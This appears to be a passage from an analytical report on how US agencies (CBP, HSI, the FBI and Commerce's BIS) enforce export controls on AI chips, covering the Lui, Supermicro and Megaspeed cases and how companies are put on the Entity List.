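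That workload figure is old, and it is not an inspection rate. The Enhancing Southbound Inspections to Combat Cartels Act, a bill aimed at guns and cash, gives a rough hint about more recent practice at the land border. It would require CBP to work towards inspecting at least 10 percent of the vehicles that leave for Mexico, which suggests that officers were not already inspecting that many.

Random inspections are especially likely to miss AI chips. Fifty H200s take up little room in a cargo terminal, and the same flight may carry hundreds of crates of ordinary electronics. Opening twice as many crates at random would barely improve the odds of finding the chips. A good lead would help far more, and CBP depends on OEE, HSI, the FBI and private companies for most of its good leads.

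Some members of Congress want investigators to get leads from the chips themselves. After the Tampa arrests, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for passage of the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification technology in exported chips. The technology could reveal a diversion after the goods have left Malaysia, when CBP can no longer inspect them. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, has warned that building kill switches or backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers. His objection applies more strongly to technology that can disable a chip than to technology that only reports its location.

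### HSI's export cases

HSI has far more agents than OEE and investigates a much wider range of exports. According to ICE, HSI opened 1,503 export cases in fiscal year 2023 and recorded 698 arrests, 292 convictions and 1,511 seizures. Many of the arrests and convictions will have come from cases opened in earlier years, so dividing them by the number of new cases does not give a success rate.

These totals cover everything from rifle parts to aircraft components, and ICE did not publish a separate figure for AI chips. Chip cases must be a very small part of the work, because prosecutors had charged only 17 people in them by mid-November 2026 across all the agencies, compared with 698 arrests in one year. HSI's work on chips could therefore rise or fall sharply and leave its yearly totals almost unchanged.

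The number of seizures is also hard to interpret. A seizure may be a crate of servers or a single rifle sight sent by mail, and HSI and CBP may both count it if both took part. GAO's 2012 warning about targets based on such counts applies to chip cases too, because tracing shell companies in three countries is slow.

### The move to immigration work

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14159, which directed the Homeland Security Secretary to ensure that HSI's "primary mission" was enforcing immigration law and other federal laws on illegal entry and unlawful presence. HSI kept its power to investigate exports, but managers who were short of agents were to put immigration enforcement first.

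Reuters reported in March 2025 that Homeland Security investigators who specialised in money laundering were raiding restaurants and other small businesses in search of unauthorised workers. In September 2025 David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the administration's immigration policy, analysed an internal ICE document on staff diverted to deportation work. He put the share of HSI agents diverted at about nine in ten. An agent might spend some weeks on immigration arrests and then return to an investigation, so HSI's capacity for other cases may have fallen by less than nine-tenths.

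The closest evidence on exports comes from an HSI investigation into black-market Iranian oil. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the shift had slowed the investigation for months, and that tankers and money had disappeared in the meantime. Similar delays could harm chip cases, because smugglers can close a shell company and open another within weeks. Hsu's network sent out another load of chips less than three weeks after BIS stopped his goods in Atlanta.

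The Department of Homeland Security rejected the newspaper's conclusion that its other missions had suffered. The Tampa case partly supports the department, since HSI helped secure an indictment in November 2025, ten months after the order. But the two completed exports took place between October 2024 and January 2025, and the Justice Department has not said when the investigation began or how much of the work HSI did after its priorities changed. One indictment also can't show how many new leads agents were unable to pursue.

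Any damage to export enforcement will take time to appear in the statistics. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such investigations, told Gerut that most cases take years to develop. The arrests HSI reports for 2025 and 2026 will partly reflect work its agents did before the order. If agents opened fewer export cases in those years, indictments would fall later.

Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025, much of it to hire deportation officers and expand its work. The new officers could free HSI's agents to return to their investigations. Whether the agents go back to export cases depends on their managers, who must still treat immigration as the primary mission unless the president changes the order.

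Concurrent jurisdiction offers some protection, because OEE can still pursue a smuggler when HSI's agents are busy elsewhere. If HSI alone had enforced export controls, the president's order would have affected all export enforcement. But OEE's agents already have heavy caseloads and rely on Homeland Security's officers to watch the ports.

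## The Lui and Supermicro prosecutions and the role of the FBI

The Justice Department did not list the FBI among the investigators in the Tampa case, but the bureau was prominent in two much larger cases in 2026. One is against Greg Lui, a computer dealer near Los Angeles. The other is against a co-founder of Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer), a Californian maker of AI servers, and two of his associates. Of the four defendants, only Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor charged in the Supermicro case, had pleaded guilty by early December 2026. The accounts of what the other three did come from prosecutors.

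### Greg Lui's shipments to Malaysia

A grand jury indicted Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

Lui and his partners allegedly bought servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 using false documents about who would use them and where, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA. They allegedly shipped the servers to Malaysia, Singapore and other places that needed no licence, then re-exported them to China. Two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

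Prosecutors say that in one order, in January 2024, Lui asked a manufacturer for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million, and that he and a partner then had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. The packing list indicated that the machines contained chips that could not go to China without a licence. In New Jersey, Hsu's associates had disguised the chips, but a customs officer could have opened Lui's crates, found what the packing list described and had no reason to hold them, because the alleged lie was about where the servers would go after Malaysia.

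In March 2024 one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If so, a foreign official had evidence of the diversion two and a half years before Lui's arrest. Prosecutors have not publicly explained why the partner sent the email, or whether the official told anyone in the United States. If Malaysia did pass the information on promptly, Earthmade still received money for months afterwards. Otherwise, American investigators missed a lead that they could not have got by sharing information among US agencies.

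Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate ECRA and the EAR, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The ECRA and money laundering counts each carry up to 20 years in prison.

Officials from the FBI, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS) and BIS all commented on the arrest, but only the FBI's official described the investigation. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs FBI counterintelligence, said that "the FBI's investigation revealed" the sales. This could mean that the FBI discovered the scheme or that it followed up someone else's lead. Rozhavsky also thanked private-sector partners, so a manufacturer or shipping company may have helped. The regional head of DCIS spoke about protecting technology that gives American forces an advantage, and David Peters of BIS spoke about his agency's commitment to enforcement.

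Rozhavsky alleged that Lui had sold servers to the Chinese government. The news accounts of the indictment do not go that far, and MyNewsLA mentions only a "China-based buyer". A government buyer would help explain why the FBI's counterintelligence staff were interested, but the charges do not depend on it, since a sale to a private Chinese company would also have needed a licence.

The Justice Department did not name the servers' manufacturers. Kovar (2026) found in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model. This is not enough evidence to connect Lui with the Supermicro case.

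### Supermicro's customer in Southeast Asia

According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed the Supermicro indictment on 19 March 2026. It charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. The other defendants are Sun and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran Supermicro's office in Taiwan. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California that day. Chang remains in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

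In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 by prosecutors, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, before a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

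CBP would have found this route difficult to question. On the first leg, a well-known manufacturer was sending its products to its own premises in Taiwan. The servers went into unmarked boxes only after they had left the United States.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought a total of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often treat this as the value of the goods smuggled. They say at least $510 million worth reached China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025. The full amount is probably higher, because they say the scheme ran for much longer.

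That same May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren quoted the remark in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. They pointed out that Singapore was already investigating diversion and that Malaysia's imports of these chips had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year. Both were good reasons to suspect smuggling through the region, though neither identified Company-1.

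Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors refer to it only as a US manufacturer. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that the company said it had cooperated with investigators and that prosecutors told it about the indictment on the day of the arrests. In August it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Dummy servers for two inspections

Prosecutors say that the defendants had to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff as well as the government. In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Its staff recorded 2,107 machines, according to EconoTimes, but the indictment alleges that these were non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. One auditor was allegedly away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

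Commerce arranged its own inspection that December. On 18 December, the day before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck these on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and lied to a Commerce officer about the servers.

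A check that compares serial numbers with a sales list can fail if somebody has moved the stickers. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed these dummies, but an inspector can't easily do that in a storage warehouse, which may not have enough power or cooling. Thousands of AI servers still in boxes months after delivery were themselves a reason for doubt, because companies buy these machines to use them and they lose value quickly.

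Prosecutors describe the staging as "an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection but don't say whether the officer accepted the dummies or noticed something wrong and reported it. BIS has not published the result.

After the indictment, Banks and Warren asked Commerce to review its licences for advanced chips going to China and several Southeast Asian countries, and not to renew any until it had independently checked the users in person. Such checks are better than relying on a seller's assurances, but Commerce had already sent somebody in person in December, and inspectors also need a way to tell a working server from a copy. A review of licences could miss a buyer like Company-1 if it was in a country such as Malaysia, where its purchases would have needed no licence at the time.

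### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three. Defrauding the United States includes using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work, so a conspiracy to lie to Commerce inspectors can qualify even if the government loses no money.

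Sun has therefore admitted taking part in the conspiracies. The published reports do not quote his description of what he did, so the details about the hair dryer and the law firm still come from the indictment. His plea also does not prove anything against Liaw. To use what Sun knows at a trial, prosecutors would have to call him as a witness.

Sun pleaded guilty under a deal whose details were not public at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes later reported that the agreement requires him to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes dates the agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea, but does not explain the gap. The court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027.

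Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026 (Börse Express, 2026, *Super Micro Computer Aktie*). Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that it had moved to March 2027 because Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to Liaw's defence. According to EconoTimes, the most recent of these reports, he is due in court on 3 May 2027.

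### What the agencies knew before the December inspection

The US attorney in Manhattan credited the Supermicro investigation to BIS and to the counterintelligence and cyber division of the FBI's New York office. He also thanked the FBI's San Francisco office and the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which asks foreign governments for evidence. He did not mention HSI.

None of them has said what first made anyone suspicious. Commerce may have checked Company-1 because of the size of its orders and then found a problem. The FBI may have heard about the scheme from an informant or an intelligence source. A supplier may also have reported it, since Nvidia told Gerut that its own checks on customers had led to prosecutions, though it did not say which ones. Supermicro's August audit may have been a response to a warning or a routine visit.

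The timing suggests that an investigation was under way before the inspection. Prosecutors announced the charges in March, three months after the dummies were filmed, with evidence from encrypted messages and from events in several countries. Investigators starting in December would have had to gather all of it very quickly.

If the FBI was already investigating in December, it may have known when the Commerce officer visited the warehouse that the real servers were in China. That would not necessarily mean that the agencies had failed to share information. BIS could have known everything the FBI knew and gone ahead because cancelling the visit would have alerted the suspects and any lies they told would be further evidence. Sun's alleged false statements became part of the case.

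It would have been a failure if BIS had sent the officer without knowing about an FBI investigation, because the officer might have asked a question that exposed the investigation or cleared a company that the FBI knew to be a front. Deconfliction is supposed to prevent this, but nobody has said whether BIS checked Company-1's name with the E2C2 or the FBI before the visit.

Prosecutors have not said whose cameras made the recording or when investigators first saw it. The cameras may have belonged to the warehouse, and the FBI may have obtained the recording weeks later. The public evidence therefore shows that somebody tried to deceive one agency, but not that another agency knew about the deception at the time.

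Whoever noticed first was late, since the inspection took place seven months after the shipments of April and May 2025. Those shipments alone were worth more than three times everything Hsu agreed to buy.

### What the FBI adds

The FBI's main advantage in chip cases is that it can learn about a buyer without starting from an export. Its counterintelligence agents watch people who work for foreign governments, recruit informants among their contacts and read what the intelligence agencies collect abroad. They may hear that a Chinese institute has obtained a batch of H200s before anyone knows which exporter supplied them. The FBI therefore has some chance of finding a diversion in which all the American paperwork looks correct, whereas CBP starts from a declared shipment and OEE often starts from export papers.

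Intelligence can be hard to use in court. Prosecutors who want to use evidence from surveillance authorised by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must notify the defendant, who can challenge it. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, but if the summary is not enough for a fair trial, the government may have to drop a charge or reveal the secret. Agents therefore often use intelligence to decide where to look and then collect ordinary evidence such as bank records. The Lui and Supermicro announcements do not mention intelligence surveillance, but they probably would not even if it had started both cases.

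The government can still use secret information to stop a shipment without going to court. The FBI can give CBP the name of a freight forwarder or suggest that BIS consider a company for the Entity List. This works only if the FBI is willing to share the name, and agents are reluctant to pass on leads that could endanger a source, which is also why those leads are hard to use at trial.

The bureau also has police resources on a scale that OEE lacks, including more than 50 field offices, surveillance teams, and specialists who recover messages from phones and computers. Prosecutors say that the Supermicro defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to hide the scheme from US officials. Encryption protects messages in transit, but investigators can read them on a seized phone or get them from a participant. Prosecutors have not said how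 they obtained the defendants' messages.

Another reason to involve the FBI is that the Attorney General can assign it money laundering cases, so its agents could trace the $176 million that Earthmade received from Malaysia.

The FBI's attachés can ask foreign police for help, and foreign prosecutors may bring their own cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes did not report whether American agents had helped. BIS is also adding staff overseas, since Congress has provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to Gerut. An officer in Taiwan would be near the facilities that Supermicro's servers passed through.

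### What the FBI needs from Commerce

The FBI needs BIS's licence files to prove a typical chip case. In the Supermicro case, for example, it needs them to prove the prosecutors' statement that neither the defendants nor the company ever had a licence to send the servers to China.

Investigators also need to know which rules applied on the day of each shipment. Nvidia could sell its A800 chip, a slower version of the A100, to China without a licence until Commerce tightened the rules in October 2023. Lui's alleged purchases began that year, so an agent who applied the later rule to an early shipment could mistake a lawful sale for a crime. FBI agents can learn these rules, but they also work on espionage, terrorism and fraud, and few will handle enough export cases to keep up with the changes. In the case GAO described in 2006, the FBI arrested an exporter before Commerce determined that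 the goods needed no licence.

### OEE agents in FBI offices

BIS tries to bring the two kinds of knowledge together by placing OEE agents in FBI offices. In 2025 it listed 15 such offices: five in the west (Seattle, Sacramento, San Diego, Las Vegas and Salt Lake City), three in the Midwest (Minneapolis, Detroit and Cincinnati), two in the north-east (Pittsburgh and New Haven) and five in the south (Memphis, Huntsville, Charlotte, Savannah and Tampa). OEE also has agents with the Defense Criminal Investigative Service in Denver and San Antonio.

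None of these cities has one of OEE's nine field offices or three smaller resident offices, which are in cities such as New York, Los Angeles and San Jose. The postings therefore mainly extend OEE's reach to places where it would otherwise have nobody. This is an inexpensive way for a small agency to cover a large country, but it also means that the list leaves out the FBI offices in the cities where prosecutors brought the Lui and Supermicro cases. In those cities, agents from the two agencies have to cooperate from separate buildings or through a task force.

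An OEE agent working in an FBI office can answer questions in minutes that might otherwise take a formal request. If an FBI informant in Seattle mentions a dealer who ships servers to Kuala Lumpur, the OEE agent can look up the dealer's licence history and ask a licensing officer whether the server model is controlled. The agent may also recognise a chip export case in what an FBI colleague regards as ordinary fraud. In return, OEE hears about informants and suspects that it could not have found in export papers.

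How well this works depends on what the FBI lets OEE agents see. Working in an FBI building does not give them access to every FBI file, and the most sensitive counterintelligence cases are closed even to most FBI agents. BIS does not say how many agents it has posted, whether they can search the FBI's case system, or how many investigations have come from the arrangement.

Tampa is on the list, yet the FBI received no public credit for the Janford Realtor case. The OEE agent there may have offered the case to the FBI and been turned down, or HSI may have had it first and nobody saw a reason to add another agency.

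## Megaspeed and the cases reported stalled at Commerce

OEE agents usually bring the FBI into a case because each agency has something the other lacks. But in late 2026, people familiar with Commerce's enforcement work alleged to reporters that senior Commerce officials had held back investigations into Nvidia chips in 2025, and that agents took cases to the FBI to keep them going.

The dispute centres on an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By early December 2026 nobody had reported criminal charges against it. Megaspeed has said verifiable evidence does not support press reports about its business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

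### The official account

On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice published a joint statement with Commerce about Megaspeed. The departments said they rarely discuss open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, though they did not identify the errors.

By their account, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents carried out their end-use check in Singapore the same month and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

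If this is accurate, BIS found a suspected diversion through its own monitoring, which is an argument for having a specialist agency. BIS was also asking Nvidia for records in the same month that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly denied any diversion.

Nvidia's "no sell" decision is the earliest restriction on Megaspeed in the official account. It bound only Nvidia, and Megaspeed could still have tried to buy Nvidia chips inside another manufacturer's servers or through a front company. The decision also did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. The departments did not say how many there were, or whether the agents found them all where Megaspeed had said they were.

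The transfer to the Justice Department was unremarkable in itself, since only federal prosecutors can bring charges. It is unclear what taking the lead meant in practice. The departments named neither the FBI nor HSI, so prosecutors may have kept directing the same OEE agents or given the work to another agency.

### What the totals count

The departments also defended their record. They said that under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, and that Commerce's monetary penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

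They did not list the defendants, but the number is plausible. Operation Gatekeeper has three, the Tampa case four, the Supermicro case three and the Earthmade case one. Three more men face charges over attempts to buy servers supposedly meant for Thailand. That makes 14 people in five investigations, and the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes described would be a sixth. Their total may also include companies, since Hao Global pleaded guilty alongside Hsu.

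The claim about billions of dollars seems to depend on counting all $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case. If one counts only the $510 million worth that prosecutors say reached China in three weeks, the five cases total a little over $1.1 billion, including orders that never went through.

These figures cover only cases that ended in charges, so they cannot show whether other cases stalled. Megaspeed is not among those cases. The figures also do not separate Commerce's contribution from that of HSI or the FBI, or distinguish defendants who have pleaded guilty from those who deny everything.

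The figure for penalties is harder to accept without an explanation. In April 2023, under President Biden, BIS announced a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone is $5.4 billion. Even if the departments compared yearly averages, Commerce would have to have imposed at least $1.35 billion a year since, more than five times its settlement with Applied Materials. The departments may have compared something narrower, such as particular periods or types of penalty, but they did not show the calculation. The figure also covers every kind of export case, so even if it were correct, readers could learn little from it about chip smuggling.

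### Nvidia's contacts with the bureau

The New York Times had given a different account on 9 November. It reported that Commerce investigators were "deep into a monthslong investigation" of Megaspeed when their work suddenly stopped. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces the passage. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), the halt came after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

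Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) combines reporting from Bloomberg and the New York Times into a timeline. In summer 2025, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and asked whether the bureau had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to start sending all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler. In August, Teter emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case and said Kessler had given him permission to contact them. Commerce has not said who ordered staff to go through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

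Jensen Huang has since admitted an affair with Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that US officials considered her a Chinese intelligence asset, and China has denied the spying allegations. Nvidia has said that Teter did not know about the affair when he called Kessler. The affair explains much of Congress's attention to the case, but it does not show whether anyone at Commerce slowed the investigation.

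In both accounts, the Justice Department took over the case after the June inspection, but the departments' version includes no pause and no email from Teter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case. That fits either version, since prosecutors may have wanted a promising case or may have stepped in because it had stalled. A gap of several months between the inspection and the handover would be hard to explain as a routine transfer, but neither department has published the dates.

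Commerce could have had a good reason for sending requests about Nvidia through one senior official. The bureau deals with the company constantly over licences and rules, and separate offices might otherwise make conflicting demands. But agents investigating a diversion need the seller's records early, because the seller knows which serial numbers it shipped and to whom. Commerce's power to demand those records is less useful to agents if they first need permission from an official who is in regular contact with the company's lawyer. One person told CBS News that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day.

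The episode also weakens Lionel Olmer's 1983 argument for keeping enforcement close to licensing. Kessler oversees both, so he can be discussing export rules with Nvidia while deciding how hard his agents may press it for evidence about its customers. According to Senator Andy Kim's summary of his testimony, Teter said that he had direct access to shape export control rules before Commerce issued them (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Kim said that Teter also described sharing draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Companies have less reason to seek favour with an FBI or HSI supervisor, who cannot grant licences.

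### The CBS report of 3 December

On 3 December 2026, CBS News extended the accusation well beyond Megaspeed in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. It reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025 (quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Commerce investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

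CBS relied on four people familiar with the enforcement arm of BIS, according to Raw Story. It described those it quoted in general terms, such as a former official, a Commerce official and a former law enforcement official. One source said there were "50 or 60" investigations, and that they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. The former official said cases "died inside Commerce". The Commerce official said investigations of some high-volume chip exporters "just went away".

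A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he had interfered in cases "completely false". The denial, as reported, covers only Lutnick's own conduct, not whether the cases stalled for some other reason or whether Kessler, whom the sources also accused, held them up. Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

Four people are better evidence than one, but they may have worked together and formed their view of events together, and only one of them gave the figure of 50 or 60. CBS had reported similar complaints in mid-November in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, in which former Commerce officials described "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Some of the same people may have spoken for both stories.

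An official may also close a case for a good reason. Nvidia's executives could have shown that a suspicious buyer was genuine, or the evidence may have been too weak to pursue. The case files should record when each investigation opened and closed, who closed it and why, but BIS has not released them.

It is also unclear how substantial the cases were. By the bureau's caseload figures, two or three agents would normally handle 50 or 60 cases. Losing that many would barely change the bureau's yearly totals, even if they included some of the largest diversions.

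The Supermicro prosecution offers the best chance to check the sources' claims against the public record. The former law enforcement official told CBS that it "began as an export enforcement case" at Commerce. That would settle where the case began, which prosecutors left open, and it fits the evidence that an investigation was under way before the warehouse inspection of December 2025. The official added that agents do not normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up". This is doubtful as a general rule, because BIS routinely works with both the FBI and HSI, so a partner's involvement is poor evidence that a case was obstructed.

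The December inspection suggests Commerce had not abandoned the Supermicro case, and OEE agents kept working on Operation Gatekeeper through the same year. If dozens of other investigations did stall, the interference must have been selective. The remark about high-volume exporters suggests agents may have had more freedom to pursue small dealers than companies that mattered commercially to Nvidia, but one remark is not enough to establish this.

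If CBS's sources are right, concurrent jurisdiction protected some cases from the leaders of the agency that had opened them. If Commerce had been the only agency with authority over chip exports, its agents would have had nowhere else to take their evidence. This protection depends on agents being willing to go outside their own department and on the FBI having people free to take the work. The sources did not say how many cases they sent to the FBI or how many it accepted.

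Criminal investigations have continued. Nvidia has received subpoenas in cases about possible chip smuggling to China, but it is a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The dispute over Megaspeed was also about whether Commerce should have put it on the Entity List much sooner. The Entity List, which ECRA authorises, names foreign parties that threaten national security or foreign policy. Commerce publishes the list, but the interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have seats on the committee, and Treasury joins where appropriate.

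The EAR set out the procedure in a supplement to part 744. Commerce chairs the committee, and any member agency may propose a company to the chair. The members must vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates the proposal, unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. Commerce chairs that committee and the board too. If the members do not reach a majority by the deadline, the question moves up the same way. Once they make a final decision to add a company, BIS publishes a rule in the Federal Register and does not have to ask for public comment first.

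The committee needs much less evidence than a prosecutor does. Under 15 CFR 744.11, it must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore put a company on the list without proof that it broke the law.

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule restricting exports to Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything that the EAR cover, and BIS will normally refuse. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to news reports.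 Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

BIS had to name each company because listing a company does not automatically cover its affiliates. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, but two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. It then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). During the suspension, an unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary does not face the same restrictions, but an exporter who knowingly uses it to supply Megaspeed would still break the rules.

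### Whether Commerce "has the pen"

Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the delay on Commerce. He told CNBC that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured adding Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He advised the interviewer to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Commerce did not immediately respond to Lotz's request for comment.

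Commerce has no veto under the voting rules. State and Defense sit on the committee, but the US Trade Representative does not. If Treasury also took part, State, Defense and Treasury would have had three of the five votes, enough to outvote Commerce and Energy. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have needed Energy's support. If Energy had sided with Commerce, the tie would have sent the dispute to more senior officials.

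Commerce can, however, control the timing. The 30-day limit starts only when the Commerce chair circulates a proposal, and the procedure sets no deadline for BIS to publish an addition the members have approved. A chair who opposed a listing could delay either step. The other agencies would then have to complain to Commerce's leaders or go to the White House.

Bessent was therefore right that Commerce could delay the listing, but he did not mention that his allies at State or Defense could have made a formal proposal, pressed for a vote and appealed if they lost. Nobody has reported whether either department did so. If the agencies that were "in favor" only said so in meetings, they share some responsibility for the delay.

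Megaspeed went onto the list two weeks after the New York Times report and 17 months after the end-use check in Singapore. Unless new evidence arrived in those two weeks, the publicity probably hastened the decision. Lotz and Pantazi wrote that people within the administration increasingly believed Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed.

The usual reason for delaying a listing is to avoid alerting the target, but this reason was weak after BIS agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. The Justice Department may still have asked Commerce to wait, for example to keep witnesses cooperative or to see where the company moved its chips. But the two departments did not mention any such request in their joint statement, even though it would have helped justify the delay.

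The delay mattered because, for almost all of those 17 months, chips bound for Singapore or Malaysia generally needed no licence. Listing Megaspeed would have immediately imposed a licence requirement on chips sent to it. CBP's targeting system could then have matched the company's name against export filings, and officers would have had grounds to hold crates addressed to it. Manufacturers and freight forwarders, which routinely check their customers against the list, would also have been warned.

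When BIS listed Megaspeed, a new BIS rule already required licences for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The listing goes further by covering ordinary goods as well as advanced chips and making refusal the normal outcome of a licence application. It would have had more effect in the summer of 2025, when Nvidia's private "no sell" list was the only restriction specific to Megaspeed that the departments have described.

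### Powers that no other agency can take over

Concurrent jurisdiction allowed the criminal investigation of Megaspeed to move to another department, and the Justice Department does not need the Commerce Secretary's permission to bring charges. The listing could not move in the same way, because only BIS could publish the rule, no matter how many departments supported it.

Commerce also has quicker tools that don't require a vote by the committee. Its assistant secretary for export enforcement can issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days, without warning the target, to prevent an imminent violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify an exporter in writing that sales to a certain customer need a licence. Under BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement for chips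 to more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, neither of whom has to consent.

Other agencies have partial substitutes. CBP can detain suspicious crates, but only those it finds. Treasury can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it if an executive order covers the company's conduct. Such sanctions would probably have hurt Megaspeed more than a listing, so Bessent may have had a drastic option of his own.

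Prosecution is a slow substitute for these powers. It deals with past shipments, and the evidence often stays secret for a year or more while agents build the case. An Entity List entry is public immediately and affects the next shipment. If Commerce's leaders do not want to act, the FBI may eventually catch the people behind an old diversion while honest suppliers who have had no warning go on selling to the same buyer.

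A transferred case still depends on Commerce for licence records and expert witnesses. This may be less of a problem for the Megaspeed investigation than for most, because the departments have publicly promised to work on it together.

### Lutnick's appearance before the Senate

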